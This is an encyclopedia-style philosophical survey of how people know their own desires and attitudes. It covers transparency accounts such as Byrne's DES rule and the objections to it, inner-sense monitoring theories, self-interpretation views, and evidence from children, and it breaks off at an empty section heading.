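Her answer about whether there is beer in the fridge doesn't settle whether she wants there to be beer. She can want it while thinking that there is some, while thinking that there is none, or while having no idea. Hope and fear are even harder to identify this way. Suppose she knows that her flatmate has been shopping but not what he bought. If she is looking forward to a drink, she hopes that there is beer. If she is trying to give up drinking, she may fear that there is. In both cases she has the same content in mind, the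 same evidence about the fridge and the same uncertainty, but she would go straight to the fridge if she hoped for beer and stay out of the kitchen if she feared it.

Dretske applies his distinction to desire, fear and expectation as well as thought. Knowing the content alone would still be of some use, since a woman who already knew that she wanted something could discover that it was beer and not juice. But people who ask themselves whether they want a drink, a job or a child usually have a clear idea of the object and are unsure about their attitude to it.

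### Putting the attitude into the content

In *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, Pearce (2016) thinks people know their conscious attitudes as directly as they know the contents of those attitudes. Suppose the words "I have a meeting with a student this afternoon" come to mind, and you have to watch yourself tidying your office to find out whether you believe this or want it. Pearce rightly finds this absurd. Dretske could answer that people learn the attitude quickly by some method other than introspection, but he doesn't say what that method is.

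Pearce doubts that anyone could introspect the causal roles that distinguish beliefs from desires on the standard view. He proposes instead that attitudes differ only in what they represent. On his view, a belief represents that there is beer in the fridge, while a desire represents beer's being in the fridge as rewarding. This is a version of the view that desire presents its object as good. If he is right, any privileged way of knowing a thought's content would also reveal whether it is a belief or a desire.

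Pearce illustrates how this knowledge would work by imagining someone who has to write down what each sentence on a blackboard means, when the sentences are in a language she doesn't know. She could translate them with a dictionary, but it is easier to write "Sentence 1 means that" and copy out the sentence. In the same way, he thinks, a person forms a belief about her own state by reusing its content. If the state is a desire, the reused content already includes the reward, so she doesn't need to detect anything else. But the person at the blackboard can copy every sentence correctly without understanding any of them, so the match that copying guarantees is not enough for knowledge.

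Pearce considers the objection that the woman would learn only that she represents the beer as rewarding, not that this amounts to wanting it. He answers that people at least implicitly grasp this connection, as they do the one between seeing and colours. That is plausible, but it means she has something very like one of Dretske's connecting beliefs.

A worse problem is that someone can apparently believe a thing is rewarding without wanting it. If attitudes differ only in content, this belief must have a different content from the desire. Pearce suggests that the special content of desire may be unavailable to belief, as the exact shade of a colour may be available only to vision. But a self-ascription is itself a belief, so if beliefs can't have the special content, the woman can't reuse it when she ascribes the desire to herself. If they can, the content doesn't distinguish desires from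 beliefs. She might use a rough substitute, such as the ordinary word "rewarding", but then her self-ascription could be wrong.

Belief raises a similar difficulty. People can entertain the idea that the moon is made of cheese without believing it, so Pearce needs a difference in content here too. He suggests that to entertain something is to represent it as possible. But a mathematician may suppose that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there can't be one. Pearce works out his proposal only for belief and desire, but if it were extended to fear, fear would presumably have to represent its object as threatening. Yet a doctor can believe that the beer in a patient's fridge is a threat to the patient without being afraid.

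Pearce also mentions a weaker option, on which wanting something and representing it as rewarding are different states but nearly always occur together. The woman could then notice that a beer seems rewarding to her and learn from this that she wants one, without copying a content that beliefs can't have. But she would be relying on a sign of her desire, and the sign could mislead her.

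## Knowing what one wants by considering what is desirable

If the facts about the beer in the fridge don't settle whether a woman wants one, the transparency method requires her to answer some other question about the world. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich saw no plausible way to turn questions like "What do you want to do?" into questions about the world, and concluded that the method can't be a general account of self-knowledge.

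Byrne's view in *Knowing What I Want* is that a person can learn what she wants by answering a suitable question about the options. In a 2005 remark that Lauren Ashwell quotes in *Knowing Our Desires*, he said that he could investigate his preferences "by attending to the beer and the wine". Someone who notices that the beer is cold and that the wine has been open for a week is learning about the drinks, but she may also come to know which one she wants.

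### Byrne's rule for desire

Byrne illustrates the idea with a choice between two restaurants. A companion asks him whether he wants to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He considers the food at each, the sushi bar's cool look, the Indian restaurant's garish one, and the bother of crossing town, not his present desires. He decides, usually in an instant, that the Indian restaurant is the better choice, and answers that he wants to go there. In this case he forms the desire while answering, but much the same can happen when he has wanted to go for some time. He may first think that the Indian restaurant is the best place to eat, and conclude from this that he wants to go there.

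This suggests the rule "if doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it". Byrne rejects it because it misses some desires and yields false beliefs about others. Suppose he would enjoy eating at either a sushi bar or an Indian restaurant, but slightly prefers the Indian restaurant. He also wants to eat at the sushi bar, and knows that he does, but the rule misses this desire because the sushi bar isn't the best option. Now suppose he dislikes both cuisines and finds his companion tedious, but the companion would take offence if he cancelled and would refuse to publish his poetry. Going to the Indian restaurant is then the best option, so he goes, but he doesn't want to. Many philosophers would say that he must want to in some sense, since he goes on purpose. Byrne suspects that this is a dogma. Even if it is true, he thinks a theory of self-knowledge mainly has to explain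 why an ordinary person in this position would deny wanting to go.

Replacing "best" with "desirable" deals with both cases:

> DES: If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

Eating at the sushi bar is desirable even though it comes second, and dinner with the tedious companion is undesirable even though it comes first. Byrne adds a rule for the absence of desire, NODES: if doing something is an undesirable option, believe that you do not want to do it.

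### What "desirable" has to mean

Byrne uses "desirable" in a sense he finds in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, where desirable things are "pleasant, delectable, choice, excellent, goodly", all qualities of the dinner or the drink. If the word just meant "desired", people following DES would believe that they want whatever they know they want, and the rule would explain nothing.

He also denies that people must find out whether they want something before they can judge it desirable. Suppose he passes a discussion of the mind-body problem and wonders whether to join in. He may ask himself whether the others would admire his remarks, or whether he would embarrass himself with some terrible mistake. He doesn't ask whether he wants to join in. If he joins, his desire to do so will explain why, but it wasn't one of the reasons he weighed beforehand.

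Some philosophers define the desirable as whatever a person would want in ideal conditions, free of depression, drunkenness and ignorance. Byrne thinks DES can still work under this definition. A depressed man can know that a bike ride would be enjoyable and invigorating, and conclude that he would want one if his mood lifted. He learns that the ride is desirable before he learns what he would want.

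Other mental states affect the judgment. Byrne may find the Indian restaurant desirable partly because he likes Indian food. A person can like cheeseburgers without wanting one now, or want broccoli for her health without liking it, so liking is different from wanting. Byrne thinks people can find out what they like by attending to flavours, and notes that a rat can tell good tastes from bad while presumably knowing little about its own mind. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, objects that someone who wants ice cream cares whether it tastes good to her, whatever competent judges would say, so the premise may already be about her mind.

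Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, defends a version of Byrne's account and offers an answer to this kind of worry. A man may judge a bridge unsafe partly because he notices that he feels afraid when he crosses it, but his judgment is still about the bridge. Similarly, Roche can count his preference for string instruments against learning the tuba, and his conclusion is still about learning the tuba. This seems enough to avoid circularity, since the preference isn't the desire he is trying to discover. But it means people often need to know something about their own minds before they can use DES. Roche suggests they could get that knowledge by looking outward too.

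### Where the parallel with BEL breaks down

Anyone who uses BEL already has the belief she ascribes to herself, because she must believe her premise. A person who uses DES must believe its premise too, but that guarantees only that she believes something is desirable, not that she wants it.

Byrne gives an example of judging something desirable without wanting it. He is lying on the sofa, miserable. He knows that the sun is shining and that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up. He has no doubt that the ride is desirable, but he doesn't want to go. He doesn't have a stronger desire to stay where he is either, because he doesn't care whether he stays or goes.

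DES is therefore not self-verifying. Byrne calls it "practically" self-verifying, meaning that those who follow it are usually right about what they want. This is because people tend to want what they think desirable, even when they are wrong about what is desirable. For example, walking three miles to work tomorrow might be an excellent idea for Byrne's character Pam, who would avoid a traffic jam and win a promotion for her foresight, but she knows none of this, so she wants to drive.

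In *Byrne on transparent introspection*, a review of Byrne's later book, Roche doubts whether a mere tendency is enough for privileged access, since people will make more mistakes the more often their desires and judgments diverge. Byrne can accept some loss of security here, because he already holds that people may know their desires less well than their beliefs. For example, an office worker who says he wants a cup of tea is nearly always right, and shows it by enjoying the tea, but it wouldn't be strange to doubt him if he says he wants to run the company.

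Byrne also has to explain why the man on the sofa doesn't follow DES and wrongly conclude that he wants to go cycling. He answers that people use the rule as a default, much as they expect rain when the clouds are dark unless a trusted forecaster has predicted a dry day. He proposes that a person won't draw the conclusion if she believes that she intends to do something else, that she can't do both, and that the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. The man on the sofa meets all three conditions. He sees nothing desirable about staying there, and his bicycle is within reach, so he would presumably get up if he wanted to go. His belief that he won't go cycling can't explain why he doesn't draw the conclusion, because people often want to do things that they know they won't do, such as reading a book they have left at work. His intention to do something else isn't enough to explain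 it either. Someone who has settled on the Indian restaurant may still want sushi, and will say so if the Indian restaurant turns out to be closed.

### Ashwell's cases

Ashwell argues that any account on which people learn their desires from judgments of value faces two problems. A woman may know that she wants another drink while judging it a bad idea, and she may judge that exercise would be valuable while knowing that she doesn't want any. A defender can answer the first problem by weakening what counts as valuable, so that a thing qualifies if there is something to be said for it. But many things that nobody wants meet that standard. For example, burning her family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, but she has no desire to burn them.

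Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, gives similar examples. He grants that cherry tomatoes are healthy but can't stand the sight of them. An economist might conclude that kidnapping pays well in a certain country without being tempted to kidnap anyone. If people ascribed a desire to themselves whenever they found some merit in something, they would be wrong about what they want far more often than they are.

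In a 2013 paper, Ashwell also changed the sofa case so that the man thinks staying put is desirable too, because the sofa is comfortable and getting up takes effort. Byrne's conditions no longer hold, so nothing stops the man from concluding that he wants to go cycling, yet he may know that he doesn't. Shimamura describes someone who isn't apathetic and spends the evening writing a paper, which she finds desirable. She knows that she doesn't feel like catching up on Japanese politics, although she finds that desirable as well.

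Byrne's conditions may also stop people from ascribing to themselves desires that they have. In *A puzzle about desire*, Jared Peterson discusses someone who goes out to meet Sam when she could have stayed in and read, and argues that the case puts Byrne in a dilemma. If meeting Sam is neither desirable nor better, Byrne's conditions would prevent her from concluding that she wants to read, even if she does. If Byrne insists that meeting Sam must be better in some way, since otherwise she would not have gone out, then he should say the same about staying on the sofa, and his explanation of that case fails.

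### Roche's defence

In his 2018 book, Byrne replied to Ashwell that cycling can have attractive features and still put someone off because it will be tiring. Roche notes that this reply doesn't cover someone who judges cycling desirable all things considered. His version of the method requires an all-things-considered judgment from the start. Learning the tuba is desirable in some ways, since he loves music and knows a good teacher. But he has little time and a bad back, so he judges it undesirable on the whole and correctly concludes that he doesn't want to learn. This requirement also handles the case of the family photographs, since few people would judge that burning them is desirable on the whole.

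Roche offers two explanations of Ashwell's man on the sofa. Apathy may have affected his judgment as well as his desires, so he no longer finds cycling desirable overall. Alternatively, he may still find it desirable but realise from his behaviour and feelings that he doesn't want to go. People apply to themselves the methods they use to work out what others want, and Roche thinks evidence from behaviour and feelings can lead them to skip DES or reject its result.

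Roche also gives a reason to expect desires and judgments of desirability to agree. He wants to watch the television series *Severance* tonight, partly because it raises philosophical questions about personal identity. His interest in those questions also leads him to judge that watching it would be desirable. The desire and the judgment match because they have a common cause. They can match even when a person's values are mistaken. For example, a man who sees nothing desirable in ending sexism in hiring probably doesn't want it to end.

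The remaining cases are people who want what they think is undesirable. Roche's smoker, Sinclair, keeps checking his watch before his break and can't stop picturing a cigarette, but has decided that he urgently needs to quit. In a case Gary Watson described in 1975, an exasperated mother briefly wants to drown her screaming baby. Roche suggests that both may have urges rather than desires. He thinks urges are always conscious and respond less to reasons than desires do. If these urges are in fact desires, Sinclair and the mother could know about them from the accompanying images and emotions.

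Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. When someone wants what she judges undesirable, Roche can call the want an urge or say that she learned of it in another way. His case for agreement between desire and judgment rests largely on everyday examples, and he admits that it isn't conclusive. If people learn of their cravings in another way, the theory also loses some of the cases in which looking outward seemed most natural. When Shimamura craves a second piece of cheesecake that he knows will make him feel sick, his attention is on its silky surface, its smell and its taste. Shimamura makes this point against Richard Moran, who also holds that people learn what they want by considering what is desirable, but only when the desire depends on their reasons. The same point applies to the desires Roche calls urges.

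### Desire as an appearance of the good

The man on the sofa judges the ride to be good but doesn't want it. This counts against the view that wanting something is just judging it to be good, which would close the gap between judging and wanting. A weaker view is that when people want something, it appears good to them, whether or not they judge it to be good. Appearance and judgment can differ, as they do in a familiar illusion. Marcus credits Sergio Tenenbaum with the idea that desire is an appearance of the good, and Baker points out in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* that Ashwell's positive proposal seems to depend on it.

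Ashwell proposes that people learn what they want from how things strike them. This explains both of her problem cases. The extra drink looks attractive to the woman even though she has good evidence that it would be a mistake. Her dentist has persuaded her that flossing is desirable, but flossing has never looked attractive to her. Another person may judge a hobby valuable because he remembers loving it, although for now it has lost its appeal. In each case, what the person wants depends on how attractive the thing looks to them, not on how desirable they judge it to be.

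Like Morgan's account of seeing, the proposal starts from appearances, and it faces a similar difficulty. Shimamura objects that "Does this appear desirable to me?" is a question about one's own mind, so Ashwell has replaced one question about the self with another. A defender could say that the woman attends only to the tempting drink and never asks that question. But then something in her must respond to the drink's tempting look while ignoring her belief that flossing is desirable.

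Shimamura also doubts that people always see what they want in a favourable light. Michael Stocker described a mood in which a person's day has gone so badly that he feels he might as well ruin the little he has achieved. If Stocker is right, ruining it appeals to him because doing so seems to have no value. Defenders of the view reply that ruining it must at least look attractive to him, but Shimamura thinks this assumes what they need to show.

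Ashwell concludes that her proposal falls short. Some research suggests that separate brain systems produce liking and motivation. If so, something could look delightful to a person who felt no inclination to get it, and she would presumably know that she felt none. To find out whether she felt drawn to it, she would have to notice an inner push or pull.

Ashwell also cites evidence from children. Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman found that children recognise at about two and a half that different people want different things. They typically don't contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after the age of three. If desirability looked to children like a property of the cake, Ashwell argues, they should expect everyone to want the cake. This evidence is less direct, because a child might learn that other people turn down cake and still find out that she wants it from how good it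 looks. Ashwell concludes that to know our desires we have to attend to the object but also "keep one eye on ourselves".

### Whether the method is still economical

Byrne thinks the main advantage of his account over inner sense is that it needs no special faculty. Baker argues that the account loses this advantage once Byrne extends it beyond belief. Baker relies on Ashwell for the case of desire. She admitted in her 2013 paper that her proposal might require an additional capacity for perceiving value. Baker's own arguments concern perception and intention. The argument about intention affects DES directly, because the man on the sofa has to know what he intends before he can tell that the rule doesn't apply.

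Byrne's rule for intention takes a person from believing that she will do something to believing that she intends to do it. He makes an exception when she thinks that her belief about what she will do rests on evidence. For example, a student who expects to fail an exam because she hasn't prepared doesn't conclude that she intends to fail. Baker imagines two people who have overeaten at every past party and who both believe that they will eat too much cake at the next one. The first is predicting from his record and doesn't yet intend to overeat. The second has already given in and intends to do it. To use Byrne's rule correctly, each must know whether his belief rests on his record. By using BEL, they could learn only that they have the belief, and they couldn't learn what it rests on from any fact about cake or parties. Baker concludes that they would need a special capacity for introspection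 after all.

Byrne could reply that the basis of a belief might affect whether someone draws the conclusion even if she has no opinion about that basis. He would then have to revise his exception, which requires her to have such an opinion. He would also have to explain how people's reasoning comes to be so selective, as Barnett demanded in the case of belief.

Roche also asks why anyone makes these inferences. If people are born disposed to infer "I want that" from "that would be desirable", Byrne's account looks more like inner sense than he admits. If they learn to do it, Byrne needs to explain how they learn an inference that Boyle considers mad. In his later paper, Roche speculates that people discover the method because it is useful, perhaps helped by implicitly recognizing that how things are bears on what attitudes they ought to have.

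Byrne could keep BEL and accept an inner scanner for desires, but he rejects the scanner for the same reason that he rejects a special mechanism for knowing that one sees. It could break down on its own, and he thinks this never happens. Roche answers that it might happen without anyone noticing, even the person herself, because she could still work out most of her desires from what she did or found desirable.

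### Starting from something other than desirability

Jordi Fernández holds that people can base their self-ascriptions of desire on the grounds of those desires. A man who feels thirsty has an urge to drink. Such an urge normally gives rise to a desire to drink, so his thirst supports the belief that he wants a drink. For many other desires, the ground is a judgment that something is valuable. Fernández describes this method as looking outward, because someone who wonders whether he wants a drink will think about having one. But he adds that the man will consider whether he feels like having one, and as Marcus points out, that is a question about the man's mind. Marcus also doubts that bodily sensations are detailed enough for someone to know from them that he wants apple juice rather than pear juice.

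Shimamura thinks that Byrne and Ashwell ask the wrong question. Answering "Is the shop shut?" reveals a belief because it exercises the ability to believe. Answering "Would a beer be desirable?" exercises the same ability, when it should exercise the ability to want. Shimamura therefore looks for a question that a person answers by wanting something. He uses "desire" for any state that disposes a person to bring something about unless she has a stronger contrary motive or thinks it can't be done. For an unopposed desire, his question is "Will I do this, whether or not there is evidence that I will?" The clause about evidence excludes predictions like that of a man who expects to get up at seven tomorrow because he always does, without particularly wanting to. For a desire that other motives outweigh, the question is whether the person would do it, other things being equal. For something outside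 her control, such as a friend's safety in a hurricane, it is whether she would choose it if she could.

The first question gives the wrong answer for a student who says, "I will study, though I don't want to." Shimamura replies that the student is motivated to study and so has a desire in Shimamura's broad sense. The reply is consistent, but Byrne designed DES for the ordinary sense, in which neither the student nor the man at the tedious dinner wants to do what he does.

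Shimamura's questions about what one would do have a different weakness. He imagines sincerely telling a sick friend's wife that he would do anything he could to help. The friend needs a million-dollar operation. In the example, Shimamura then learns that he has won a million dollars in a lottery, and finds that he would rather spend it on other things. He accepts that people will make more mistakes about their desires when the hypothetical question is harder to answer, and offers this as a prediction that psychologists could test. But if he can sincerely answer yes without having the motive, then answering yes isn't the same as wanting, and the question loses its supposed advantage over Byrne's.

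Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, abandons the idea that we learn what we want by looking outward. In her example, Katherine is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She doesn't know whether she wants a second child. Over the following weeks she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn and feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child, and sees whether the thought settles. If she notices that she always imagines a child exactly like her son, she may conclude that she really wants to have his childhood over again. Katherine asks why she keeps having these images and feelings and infers the desire that best explains them, a method Lawlor calls causal self-interpretation.

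Lawlor distinguishes what a person wants from what she should want. Katherine might decide that a second child would be good for the family and still wonder whether she wants one. DES is poorly suited to that question, since she has already decided that having one is desirable. Lawlor's method is a good fit, but it gives Katherine less assurance that her answer is right. If the self-ascription is right, she should feel settled and start to look forward to things. But Lawlor concedes that some people will accept any answer to stop wondering.

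Marcus argues that such an inference also can't explain the knowledge people have when they act on a desire. In his example, Issa is hungry and asks her roommate Rudy what she, Issa, wants to eat. Rudy tells her that she wants ice cream, because Issa is always happy when she has it and disappointed when she has anything else. Issa now has excellent evidence of what she wants, but when she goes to the freezer, she is acting on Rudy's advice. Marcus thinks she would be in much the same position if she had inferred the desire from her own moods. He contrasts her with someone who wakes at night longing for ice cream and goes straight to the freezer.

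On Marcus's account, which he bases on Aristotle, wanting ice cream is taking pleasure in imagining eating it. The pleasure presents the ice cream as something to pursue, so the person who wakes at night doesn't have to infer the desire. Marcus limits the account to desires connected with enjoyment. A father who wants to divide the bacon equally among his children knows that he wants to simply because he has judged it fair. That restriction seems right, but Marcus's conclusion about mistaken desires is surprising. If a woman longs for an affair with a film star, has one, and is miserable throughout, Marcus says that she only thought she wanted it, because a person really wants only what would give her the pleasure she anticipates. Most people would probably say that she did want it and that getting it was a mistake. On Marcus's view, Katherine can't be sure that she wants a second child until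 she finds out what having one is like.

### Desires that nobody is feeling

Someone who has wanted for ten years to see Lisbon spends most of that time taking no pleasure in the thought of it and feeling no pull towards it. On the most common view, her desire is a disposition, for example to book a flight if she has the money and the time. Peterson argues that this view leads to a puzzle. He finds each of these claims plausible, but they can't all be true:

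- All desires are dispositions.
- People have privileged access, which for Peterson includes peculiar access, to some of their desires.
- People do not have privileged access to any disposition.

A wine glass's fragility, for example, depends on what would happen if someone dropped it, and nothing happening to it on the shelf shows this. The same is true of a disposition to book flights. Philosophers who think that people are directly aware of some mental states usually have in mind states such as pains, which are just as they seem, but a disposition can exist without seeming any way at all.

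Someone who thinks that all desires are dispositions could try to reject the last claim by explaining how people know these dispositions. Peterson argues that the existing accounts don't help. DES is too unreliable, because people can judge something desirable without being disposed to pursue it. Lawlor's method seems more promising, since people can notice the effects of their dispositions. But a woman may enjoy thinking about Lisbon without being disposed to go there, so her enjoyment is weak evidence of that disposition. Better evidence would have to be more closely connected with action, such as a felt urge to go. Peterson thinks that such a state would already be a desire, and that it isn't merely a disposition, because she feels it.

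He therefore rejects the first claim and holds that some desires are conscious feelings. This explains how someone can have privileged access to a longing for Lisbon while she feels it, but not how she could have the same access to the desire she has had for ten years. Peterson doubts that she could reliably infer that lasting desire even from the longing, since people can have such feelings without one.

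Stored beliefs are easier to reach than desires, since someone who recalls the capital of Denmark is drawing on the belief she wants to know about. But if she asks herself whether a trip to Lisbon would be desirable, she may recall an opinion she formed ten years ago. Roche accepts that such opinions may no longer match a person's desires, and thinks the method works best when the judgment is fresh. The person could make a fresh judgment by thinking about the trip again, but she might find it just as desirable and still not want to go.

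## Rival mechanisms: inner monitoring and self-interpretation

The woman who has wanted for ten years to see Lisbon can say so, even if she could not learn that she still wants to by thinking about the city. Some mechanism inside her may detect the desire, or she may infer it from what she feels, says and does, much as a friend would but with more evidence.

### Scanning one's own mind

David Armstrong, who described introspection as self-scanning in the brain, thought that people couldn't even do mental arithmetic without it, because someone multiplying in her head has to register which stage she has reached before taking the next step. In his 1968 chapter on introspection, he concludes that purposeful thinking requires awareness of one's current mental state, as purposeful movement requires perception. But a pocket calculator also keeps track of intermediate results, without having beliefs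 about its own states. The person multiplying needs the number she has reached, but it isn't clear that she also needs to think that she is calculating.

Armstrong's theory is more helpful on the problem of attitude. It holds that a mental state is a state of a person that is apt to cause certain behaviour, so introspection has to provide information about something quite abstract. He compares introspection to feeling pressure on the skin. A person can feel that something is pressing on her arm, and how hard, without learning anything else about it. Pressing harder seems to be just having a greater tendency to dent or move the flesh. If touch can produce beliefs about a tendency, a scanner might produce the belief that one wants a beer without displaying all the dispositions that make up the desire. The scanner could also make mistakes, as in Armstrong's example of a person whose fear causes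 him to believe that he is angry.

Lycan, whose version of inner sense Dretske attacked along with Armstrong's, thinks of the scanner as a set of attention mechanisms directed at the person's own mental states. He argues against Dretske that being aware of something requires representing it, so a woman who is aware of being in pain must have a second state that represents the first. Dretske could agree, since he also holds that a person who introspects represents her experience as a representation. They disagree about how she comes to do so. Lycan adds that people can shift their attention among their sensations at will, for example from the noise of traffic to an ache in one foot. Dretske could reply that they are then attending to the street and the foot, not to their sensations. Charles Siewert objects in *Consciousness Neglect and Inner Sense* (2001) that Lycan relies on a kind of higher-order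 representation that doesn't involve concepts, without explaining it well enough to justify applying it to ourselves.

*In My 'Mind's Eye'* (Macdonald 2014) gives an example that is harder for Dretske to redescribe. A driver on her way home suddenly realises that she isn't concentrating on the road because she has been going over that day's interview for a promotion. A train of thought already under way seems to have caught her attention, without her asking herself any question about the interview. Macdonald concludes that a reliable causal process led from the thought to her awareness of it, though she doesn't think this requires a scanner. Using BEL, the driver could start from the premise that the interview went badly and conclude that she believes it went badly, but not that she has been brooding about it for the last five minutes.

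### Copying a belief or a desire

Nichols and Stich make the most definite proposal for a monitoring mechanism in *Reading One's Own Mind*. They assume that a person has a belief or desire by having a representation stored in the right way, and they picture the two kinds of storage as a "belief box" and a "desire box". Each box stands for a cluster of causal properties shared by all beliefs or all desires, not for a place in the brain.

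To produce knowledge of a belief, the mechanism copies a representation, such as "the shop is shut", from the belief box, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ...", and places the result back in the belief box. For a desire, it copies a representation from the desire box and puts it into the frame "I want ...". The result still goes in the belief box, because it is a belief about what the person wants. Nichols and Stich remark that such a mechanism would be trivial to build.

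An inner monitoring mechanism would solve several of the problems with DES. Because the mechanism takes the woman's belief that there is beer in the fridge and her desire that there should be some from different boxes, it gives them different frames. She needn't consider whether beer is desirable. Byrne's man on the sofa has no desire to go cycling, so there is nothing for the mechanism to copy, however highly he thinks of cycling. The mechanism could also reach hopes and fears, which the woman wouldn't discover by asking about the fridge.

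Copying a stored state may also be trivial, because the state is in its box whether or not anyone is thinking about it, but something has to find it first. A person has an enormous number of stored states, and Nichols and Stich say only that the mechanism does its copying "when activated". When someone asks the woman where she would like to travel, something has to find Lisbon among everything else she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hill thinks that judgments about lasting beliefs and desires must involve complicated searches of long-term memory.

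The philosopher Alvin Goldman's main criticism is that Nichols and Stich don't explain how the mechanism tells a belief from a desire. He doubts that a simple mechanism could detect the dispositions that distinguish them. If beliefs and desires were stored in separate places, the mechanism could tell them apart by having a separate connection to each. But the belief and desire "boxes" are only clusters of causal properties, so all desires would also need something physical in common for the mechanism to respond to, and nobody has said what that is. Goldman adds that copying a state's content leaves out its strength. A person usually knows, for example, that she wants to see Lisbon more than Rome, or that she is fairly sure but not certain that the shop is shut.

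Goldman's own account separates recognising a state's type from identifying its content, much as Dretske separated knowing that one thinks something from knowing what one thinks. A person recognises the general type of her state, and perhaps its strength, by attending to the state and classifying it. She identifies its content by reusing that content. Goldman once suggested that she recognises the type by how the state feels. That is plausible for surprise or disappointment, but a belief about the shop's hours has no obvious feel, and a desire held for ten years has none for most of that time.

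The copying mechanism does worst with perception. Nichols and Stich doubt that a representation could capture everything about an experience, so they propose a separate set of mechanisms for percepts, but admit that they don't know how to describe these in more detail. Dretske's account, by contrast, has most trouble with desires, which a copying mechanism could handle easily.

### Whether a monitor could fail by itself

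Nichols and Stich think the isolated breakdown that Byrne says never happens may already have happened. They distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. Predicting that someone who wants ice cream will walk to the shop is an example of reasoning. On their view, people use the monitor to detect their own mental states. They use a body of knowledge about minds, which psychologists call a theory of mind, to detect other people's states and to reason about anyone's, including their own. So the monitor and the theory of mind should each be able to fail while the other still works.

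They point to autism as evidence that the monitor can work even when theory of mind is impaired. In a 1994 study, Russell Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith gave beepers to three adults with Asperger's syndrome and asked them to write down what they were experiencing whenever the beeper sounded. Two managed this, and one of them reported that he was trying to work out the way to his appointment by picturing himself walking along the street. The third reported nothing in response to the beeps but could discuss his current experience in interviews.

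Nichols and Stich cite schizophrenia as an example of the opposite pattern. Some patients feel that an outside force moves their limbs or removes their thoughts. Christopher Frith and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with such symptoms could answer questions about other people's minds quite well. Hurlburt tried his beeper method on four patients with schizophrenia. One, who had symptoms throughout, couldn't do the task at all, and another could do it only until his symptoms appeared.

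This evidence is suggestive but thin. All three adults with Asperger's syndrome could pass simple tests of theory of mind, so they may have applied that theory to themselves. A patient who feels like a puppet when she picks up a comb has lost the sense of controlling her hand, but she may still know that she believes the comb is hers and that she wants to use it. In *A Difficulty for Testing the Inner Sense Theory of Introspection*, Roche points out a problem for any such test. People sometimes confabulate, sincerely giving made-up accounts of their own minds, and whatever method they use to do this could also compensate for a damaged monitor. This supports his reply to Byrne that a breakdown could go unnoticed, but it also makes the monitor harder to detect.

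### Reading oneself as one reads others

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that people apply the same theory of mind to themselves as to everyone else. She thinks their self-knowledge feels direct because they are experts at using this theory. Similarly, a chess master seems to just see that a move is strong, without noticing the knowledge behind this impression.

Nichols and Stich complain that such accounts leave out what evidence people use. If it is only their own behaviour, they should have little to say when they sit still, but people can describe their thoughts in detail while doing almost nothing. In one experiment, people had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through a stretch of the alphabet in their heads, and the more letters they reported, the longer they had taken to answer. If people have further evidence, Gopnik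 needs to say what it is, and her suggestion of a vague "Cartesian buzz" doesn't help much. If the evidence is the beliefs and desires themselves, people don't need a theory of mind to know what they believe and want.

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, supplies the missing evidence. He holds that people can introspect what they perceive and imagine, including the sentences they say to themselves in inner speech, but can't introspect beliefs, desires or other attitudes. To know an attitude, they have to interpret this sensory material together with their behaviour and circumstances, which they do too quickly to notice. The experiment with the letters fits this view as well as it fits inner monitoring, because silently reciting the alphabet is inner speech.

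Carruthers would give a different account of what happens when the woman asks herself whether the corner shop is shut. She may hear herself think "It's shut", but these words could also belong to a memory of what a neighbour said, or to a guess. She takes them to express a belief because of the question she has just asked. So she has peculiar access to her belief, since nobody else hears her inner speech, but her access is only as secure as her interpretation. In Lawlor's account, Katherine slowly and deliberately interprets the words "have another". Carruthers thinks everyone interprets their own thoughts like this all the time, but usually faster and without deliberating.

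It is less clear that this describes the ordinary case. A person who understands her neighbour's remark must already have a belief about what the neighbour meant, and Carruthers gives her no direct access to that belief either. This leads to no regress as long as she can use the belief without knowing she has it. But if the system that interprets inner speech can use beliefs directly, it is unclear why it can't also report them.

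### What children say about their earlier states

Gopnik relies mainly on the mistakes of young children. In a 1988 experiment, she and Janet Astington showed children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. They asked what another child, Nicky, would think was in the box, and what the children themselves had thought before it was opened. Three-year-olds tend to answer "pencils" to questions like these, and by about four most children get them right. Children who failed one question also tended to fail the other. Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter found something similar for desire. They asked hungry children at a day-care centre whether they were hungry, let them eat as much as they liked, and then asked whether they had been hungry before the snack. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the three-year-olds said they hadn't.

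Nichols and Stich reply that the children had a correct memory from the monitor, but their immature theory of mind produced a stronger, mistaken answer. Some independent evidence supports this reply, which would otherwise look like an excuse. Tim German and Alan Leslie had children hide a biscuit and then look for it in the wrong place because someone had moved it. Children who watched a video of their own search were much more likely to mention the false belief than children who watched another child's search. If the children had never registered their own false belief, watching themselves should have made no difference.

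In other tasks, children are better at reporting their own mental states than other people's. Gopnik and Slaughter had three-year-olds look at a drawing of a turtle and then change seats. Afterwards, 75 per cent could say whether the turtle had first looked to them as if it was on its back or on its feet. In an earlier study by different researchers, only 33 to 50 per cent could say how it looked to someone sitting opposite. Over 80 per cent could say what they had just imagined, but 90 per cent misreported the thoughts of television characters who were pretending to be on an aeroplane. The tasks weren't perfectly matched, but the differences are large enough to count against the claim that children acquire both abilities together.

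None of this counts against outward-looking accounts. A child who tries to say what she thought earlier by considering what is in the box will answer "pencils". BEL is a rule for present beliefs, so knowing about a past one takes memory, or at least the idea that one's view has changed. The children's mistake is what one would expect from someone who has learned to answer questions about her beliefs by looking at the world, but hasn't yet learned when this method doesn't apply. If anything, the mistake counts against a monitor that reliably leaves a record. Carruthers himself thinks the evidence from childhood doesn't help settle the dispute.

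### Mistaken explanations

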